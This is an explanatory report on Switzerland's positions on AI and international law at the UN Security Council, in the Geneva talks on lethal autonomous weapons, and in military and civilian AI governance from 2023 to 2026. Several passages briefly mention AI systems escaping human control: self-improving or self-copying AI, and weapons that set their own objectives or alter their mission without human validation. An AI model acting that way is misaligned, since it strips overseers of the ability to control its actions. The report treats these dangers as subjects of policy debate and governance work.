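The text does not mention AI, explain how any legal rule applies to a new technology, or assign anyone to find out. The verb "acknowledges" records agreement without creating a new duty. In the last paragraph, the Council expresses a "continued commitment" to take account of scientific advances more systematically, but only "where appropriate", in line with its mandate, and as far as they affect peace and security. Because of the words "where appropriate", the Council could hold no further meetings on science and still claim to have kept this commitment.

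Swiss publicity made the result sound firmer than the adopted text. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and risks of science for peace and security* (2024), this was the Council's first presidential statement on the effects of scientific developments on peace and security. The ministry also reported that scientific advances "and their applications" must comply with international law, though the adopted sentence doesn't mention applications. It restated the full Swiss view that science does not develop in a legal vacuum and that the law governing it includes humanitarian law and human rights, a view the Council had just declined to spell out.

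### December 2024: "fully applicable"

Gürber spoke for Switzerland on 19 December 2024, less than two weeks before its Council term ended. The United States had called the meeting, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it. It was the Council's second formal meeting on AI, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025).

In his national statement, Gürber could make the legal claims that the presidential statement had left out. He told the Council that AI was spreading within an "immutable framework" of public international law, including humanitarian law and human rights law, and that existing law was "fully applicable" to AI. By saying "fully", he made the claim more emphatically than Baeriswyl had and rejected the idea that some military uses of AI escape the law. "Immutable" goes too far if taken literally, since states can amend treaties and write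 new ones, and Baeriswyl herself had asked for new prohibitions. Gürber called effective rules essential in the same speech, so he presumably meant that new technology does not displace existing obligations.

In his most pointed addition, Gürber noted that the countries leading the development of AI included members of the Council, and said they had "a special responsibility". He named none, but the United States and China clearly fit, and both have a veto. Baeriswyl had spoken of clear responsibility for states, companies and individuals. Gürber did not say what the leading states should do beyond what the law already required of everyone, so the phrase is more a political appeal than a legal claim.

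He also asked for human rights due diligence, which means looking in advance for possible harm to people's rights and acting to prevent it. He asked for human oversight as well. The French text, Switzerland's *L'intelligence artificielle et le maintien de la paix et de la sécurité* (2024), uses "contrôle humain", which can mean either checking or control. The Swiss and UN translators both chose "oversight", which is weaker than "control" because a person can oversee a system without being able to stop it. Gürber was talking about AI systems in general, so the phrase is not a Swiss definition of human control over weapons.

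Like Baeriswyl, he presented AI as useful to the Council, citing the May meeting and the Diplo Foundation reports. He also deferred, as she had, to the General Assembly, which he said had begun to establish principles, but he wanted the Council to contribute its own view of how states should govern AI. Russia's Nebenzia still opposed this, saying again in the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024) that the Council was not the appropriate place to address AI. Blinken, by contrast, wanted Council members to help set international norms and eventually enforce them.

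Gürber cited two exhibitions as evidence that Switzerland had drawn attention to AI's effects in armed conflict. Switzerland had organised both with the International Committee of the Red Cross, one during each of its Council presidencies. Alain Berset, then Swiss president, opened the first, Switzerland's *Digital Dilemmas* (2023), in May 2023. It asked visitors how much personal data they would collect as aid workers in a war, and how much they would share as civilians. The United Nations (2023) hosted it at its New York headquarters for ten days. The second, "Deepfake and You", ran from 15 to 25 October 2024, with the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne as another partner. Visitors walked through a maze that showed how easily AI can manipulate faces, and Switzerland warned that a fake video could incite violence in a conflict. Only people with a UN badge could enter, so the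 audience was largely the diplomats and officials Switzerland was trying to persuade.

The December speech did not address loss of control, although others raised it. Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta, told the Council there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk, and expected future superintelligent systems to remain under human control. South Korea's ambassador, Hwang Joon-kook, warned that threats could also come from AI "being out of human control". By then, Baeriswyl, Cassis and Gürber had each spoken at a meeting where someone raised such dangers, without responding to them.

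Gürber also left out several things that Baeriswyl had included. He did not mention biased data or gender stereotypes. He omitted the Charter from his list of applicable law, though Switzerland included it in its online summary of the speech. The largest omission was lethal autonomous weapons. Baeriswyl had supported UN work on prohibitions and restrictions, and Guterres opened the December meeting by repeating his call for such rules by 2026. Gürber referred to resolutions and a summit on military AI but said nothing about banning or restricting any weapon. One short speech is weak evidence of a change in Swiss policy.

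## 2025 and 2026: autonomous weapons, military AI and UN governance

After leaving the Council at the end of 2024, Switzerland took up AI and international law mainly in Geneva and in the General Assembly. It returned to the Council as a guest on 25 September 2025, when South Korea held an open debate on AI.

### The statement of 25 September 2025

Gürber, whom the United Nations lists as the Swiss speaker on its video page, described the dangers of AI in war in more detail than earlier Swiss speakers had. According to *Déclaration de la Suisse* (Permanent Mission of Switzerland to the United Nations, 2025), he said that AI-based decisions could be too fast for human control. He also warned against relying on AI too much, or controlling it too little, in the use of force, and said it could be unclear who was responsible for illegal or harmful results. Cassis had already raised the speed of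 decisions, and Baeriswyl had asked for clear responsibility and warned of biased data. Gürber added that undetected bias could distort the judgement of the people responsible for a decision.

He repeated that AI was not developing in a legal vacuum and concluded that "each country can already act within the existing legal framework". A government doesn't have to wait for the UN before testing its targeting software or retraining the officers who use it.

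Gürber did not mention autonomous weapons, a subject Switzerland was pursuing in Geneva. He said the Council should build on other UN work without duplicating it. Russia had long complained of duplication, but Gürber wanted the Council to keep examining AI. Cordula Droege, the chief legal officer of the ICRC, spoke shortly after him and asked states to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons as soon as possible, according to the UN transcript.

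Guatemala's foreign minister, Carlos Ramiro Martínez, went further, suggesting that the Council consider red lines for AI that improves itself, copies itself without human help, or helps make weapons of mass destruction. Gürber's remark about human control concerned the speed of decisions, and he did not discuss AI escaping control altogether.

### What Switzerland would ban and what it would restrict

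Switzerland did not always support a ban on autonomous weapons. When 22 countries supported a pre-emptive ban, Swissinfo reported that Switzerland was sceptical and preferred practical measures, with regulation if necessary, to prevent unlawful use.

By 2024 Switzerland wanted a "two-tier" international instrument that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, as it explained in a paper to the UN Secretary-General dated 24 May (Switzerland, 2024). Three months later Julien Thöni, Switzerland's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, proposed more specific bans to the expert group on autonomous weapons in Geneva. In *Remarks by the Swiss delegation*, Thöni (2024) called the first ban the "most central point".

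| Proposed treatment | Systems | Swiss source |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibit | Not reliable or predictable enough to carry out the commander's intent, or able to function outside their set limits | May 2024 paper |
| Prohibit | Effects that users cannot limit as humanitarian law requires, for example in the extent and timing of force | May 2024 paper |
| Prohibit | Otherwise impossible to use lawfully | May 2024 paper |
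| Prohibit | Operating without appropriate control or human judgement, or with effects that are not adequately predictable, reliable, traceable or explainable | Thöni, August 2024 |
| Prohibit | Able to set their own objectives, or to change their programme or mission without human validation | Thöni, August 2024 |
| Restrict | Lawful to use in principle | May 2024 paper |

The bans in the May paper stay close to existing law, which already prohibits armies from using weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Thöni's proposals go further, since no current treaty clearly forbids a weapon that hits the right targets without anyone being able to explain why it chose them. His proposed ban on systems that set their own objectives is the closest Swiss policy comes to addressing loss of control over AI, though it covers only weapons.

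Three invented cases show where the line might fall. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles, in a sector and for a period the captain has chosen, would probably be lawful with restrictions. A drone that searches a town for a week and revises its own description of an enemy fighter would fall under Thöni's ban. A drone that hunts one type of tank along a road for two hours is harder to judge, because people chose the target type, place and time but nobody approves the strike. The answer may depend on whether civilians are also using the road.

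In the May paper, Switzerland asks for "a sufficient degree" and type of human control, but does not demand that a person approve every target. People can exercise this control throughout a weapon's life, especially when choosing targets, and can build some of it into the design. For weapons in the lower tier, Switzerland wants a duty to uphold human control, as well as limits on the weapon's parameters and on where armed forces may deploy it. Switzerland does not specify how much control is sufficient, so two governments could both accept its formula and still disagree about whether a particular weapon complies.

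The ICRC (2026) recommended tighter limits in a working paper for the expert group's last session. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and allow the others to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. They could not attack a house that has become a military objective because fighters use it, for example. Neither of the Swiss texts from 2024 proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

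### Whether existing law is enough

The expert group had already accepted that existing law applies before Baeriswyl made that claim in New York. In 2019 the group agreed that humanitarian law applies to lethal autonomous weapons and that accountability cannot pass to machines, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *SIPRI Yearbook 2026*. States disagree about whether that law already requires human control. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC say it does so implicitly. The United States says that control and judgement are useful ways to comply with the law but not legal requirements in themselves.

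States that find existing law sufficient have a serious case. The existing rules govern conduct, so they don't need rewriting for each invention. Israel told the Secretary-General that autonomous weapons "may serve both military necessity and humanitarian considerations". If a machine could tell a tank from a school bus more reliably than a tired soldier, banning it could lead to more civilian deaths. A treaty would also have to define these weapons, and India, Japan and Singapore have warned that a loose definition could cover guided missiles. Switzerland accepts part of this reasoning. In its 2025 paper on military AI, it said that concerns often stem less from a technology than from how people use it, and asked for technology-neutral approaches where possible.

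The case for a treaty starts with Droege's warning to the Council that AI makes it harder for users to understand, predict and control a weapon's effects, which can make the weapon indiscriminate and therefore unlawful. She also distrusted promises of humane weapons, saying that promoters advertised chemical weapons as more benign than artillery in the First World War and called blinding lasers less lethal than bullets in the 1980s.

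Even if the optimists are right about accuracy, the legal disagreement remains. The United States reads the law as allowing an army to use a weapon without meaningful human control, provided it meets its other obligations, whereas Austria reads the law as prohibiting this. Only a shared text can settle that disagreement, so the treaty's supporters have the better argument on this point. Their argument about the treaty's reach is weaker, because a treaty does not bind the military powers that refuse to join it.

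The expert group spent much of its time on definitions. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal", while most states feared it would create a loophole for weapons that injure people or destroy property. States also argued over whether an autonomous weapon must be able to "identify" targets as well as select and attack them. Switzerland had included identification in its own definition in May 2024, but in 2025 it was among the states that thought the word could narrow the group's work too much, since selecting a target already involves identifying it.

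The group was working from a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. In November 2025, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a paper on behalf of 42 states, calling the text a "sufficient basis for negotiations". France was the only permanent member of the Security Council among the 42. The paper did not require a legally binding result, which probably made it easier to sign.

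Switzerland had taken the same position in the General Assembly's disarmament committee a month earlier. *Déclaration de la Suisse* (2025) supported negotiations once the expert group had finished, and called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons the most suitable forum. The convention's members include the main military powers, but it decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block an agreement.

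### The review conference of November 2026

Thöni presided over the convention's seventh review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference launch negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Switzerland had called for negotiations the year before but was not one of the seven, probably because it held the presidency and a president has to remain acceptable to all sides.

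Midway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Farge (2026) reported for Reuters, in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed such rules. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings.

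*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Løvold writes for Lex International, which advocates for a treaty, and parts of his account rest on what delegates told others about closed meetings. He writes that by Thursday evening the draft contained a heavily qualified sentence under which the new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

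That wording shows how governments can use Baeriswyl's 2023 claim to support different conclusions. She combined it with a call for new prohibitions, but a government that wants none can start from the same claim and conclude that existing law needs only clarification.

On Friday the supporters of a treaty made several concessions. A "framework protocol" became a "protocol", and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". Around 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3.30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Thöni told reporters that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and that states had settled on "elaborate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

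The result is a two-year mandate to elaborate, by consensus, an instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems. This goes slightly further than the expert group's previous task, to formulate "elements of an instrument". But states have not decided whether the instrument will be legally binding, and the mandate no longer mentions the two tiers that Switzerland wanted at the instrument's centre. Thöni said the talks should work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which states can regulate, so he at least expects them to follow that structure. He called the outcome a significant achievement, but he was speaking as president of the conference, so his praise is weak evidence of how satisfied the Swiss government was.

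The outcome fails to meet Guterres's call. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, he wanted a binding instrument by 2026 that would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulate all others. States now have until 2028 to produce a text that may not be binding. ABC News describes his 2026 deadline as one for launching negotiations, an easier target that states met only if "elaborate" means the same as "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, spoke of a glass "half full or half empty".

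Supporters of a treaty could move to the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto, or negotiate outside the UN, as states did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The Assembly held its first consultations on autonomous weapons in May 2025, and 96 states took part. They could discuss matters that receive less attention in Geneva, such as police use of these weapons and their spread to armed groups. Switzerland also wants the discussion to go beyond armed conflict, but in its 2024 paper it said no other forum seemed better placed than the convention to deal with the key issues. The setback in November weakens that judgement. However, a treaty without the main military powers would not bind them, and states that do join can later withdraw. In October 2025 Switzerland said it was deeply concerned about recent withdrawals from the mine and cluster munitions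 treaties.

### The General Assembly and military AI

The UN General Assembly has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Switzerland was a lead sponsor of the first and one of 16 states that introduced the draft of the second, as the catalogue entry for the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) shows. Sponsorship is a stronger sign of support than a vote in favour. The resolutions do not oblige states to accept new limits on their weapons.

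Military AI is a wider subject than autonomous weapons and includes software that analyses satellite images, predicts when a truck will break down or advises a commander to attack. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI that asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. In his report (A/80/78, dated 5 June 2025), he summarised those views without trying to reconcile them. Gürber endorsed the report's recommendation that states hold inclusive discussions to reach common understandings and reduce risks.

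In its submission for the report, Switzerland gave examples of how such software could start or worsen a conflict. A system might mistake routine troop movements for preparations to attack and prompt a pre-emptive strike. If a tool recommended aggressive action without giving reasons, commanders would have to follow it blindly or lose critical time questioning it. Switzerland therefore asked for "context-appropriate human control and judgement" over critical military decisions, "from the board room to the battlefield".

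It also wanted armed forces to manage a system from design to retirement, testing it under realistic conditions, monitoring it in use and validating it again after changes. An update can alter how software behaves, so a legal review from January may be of little use for the version an army runs in June. Switzerland is also funding standard methods for testing whether weapons comply with the law, according to the FDFA's *Conventional weapons*.

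Switzerland sought less regulation of military AI in general than of autonomous weapons. It supported principles, best practices and new norms "where needed", and wanted states to examine whether further rules were necessary and feasible. It did not propose a treaty or a list of banned uses. This fits its view that most military AI can be lawful. However, an officer who approves targets from a faulty AI-generated list could do as much harm as an autonomous weapon.

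Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin judge that work on the subject is still mostly exploratory. The Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges in 2026. UNIDIR also planned to launch a permanent centre on AI, peace and security in Geneva on 17 June 2026. Switzerland and Pakistan co-hosted a briefing with UNIDIR that day, according to Digital Watch's *UNIDIR launches platform for AI peace and security policy* (2026). The centre is meant to provide research and training and to link different negotiations, but it cannot make rules.

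### Civilian AI and Geneva as host

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a treaty, so it can place new legal duties on Switzerland, which the UN's reports and conferences of 2025 and 2026 did not. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the organisation's Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024. Switzerland took an active part throughout the year and a half of negotiations, according to the Swiss government's *Council of Europe adopts Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

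In July 2025, Gürber told the AI for Good summit that Switzerland had signed the convention, in a speech he read for the economics minister, Guy Parmelin. Signing commits a state not to undermine a treaty's purpose, but only ratification makes the treaty fully binding on it. Two months later, he recommended the convention to the Security Council as a "good example" that sets binding standards on transparency and non-discrimination and aims to fill legal gaps. It was an odd example for a debate on peace and security, because Article 3 excludes matters of national defence, such as an army's use of AI to choose targets.

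The UN chose a less binding approach to civilian AI. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, the General Assembly decided to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel is to assess evidence and the dialogue lets governments and others discuss it, but neither can impose rules. The Assembly later scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026, alongside the AI for Good summit.

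Switzerland has co-hosted that summit since 2017. In the July 2025 speech, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Welcome address* (2025), Gürber also offered to host a future summit in the AI series that began in the United Kingdom. He announced that the Federal Council had approved 269 million Swiss francs to support Geneva's role as an international centre. He welcomed the first International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment whose subjects include loss of control over AI, but did not discuss that risk himself.

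Gürber told the summit that "we are no longer debating whether regulation is necessary", only how to design it. That was a fair description of civilian AI in Europe. In the weapons talks across the city, governments were still debating whether regulation was necessary, and Switzerland's position as host gave it no power to overrule them.
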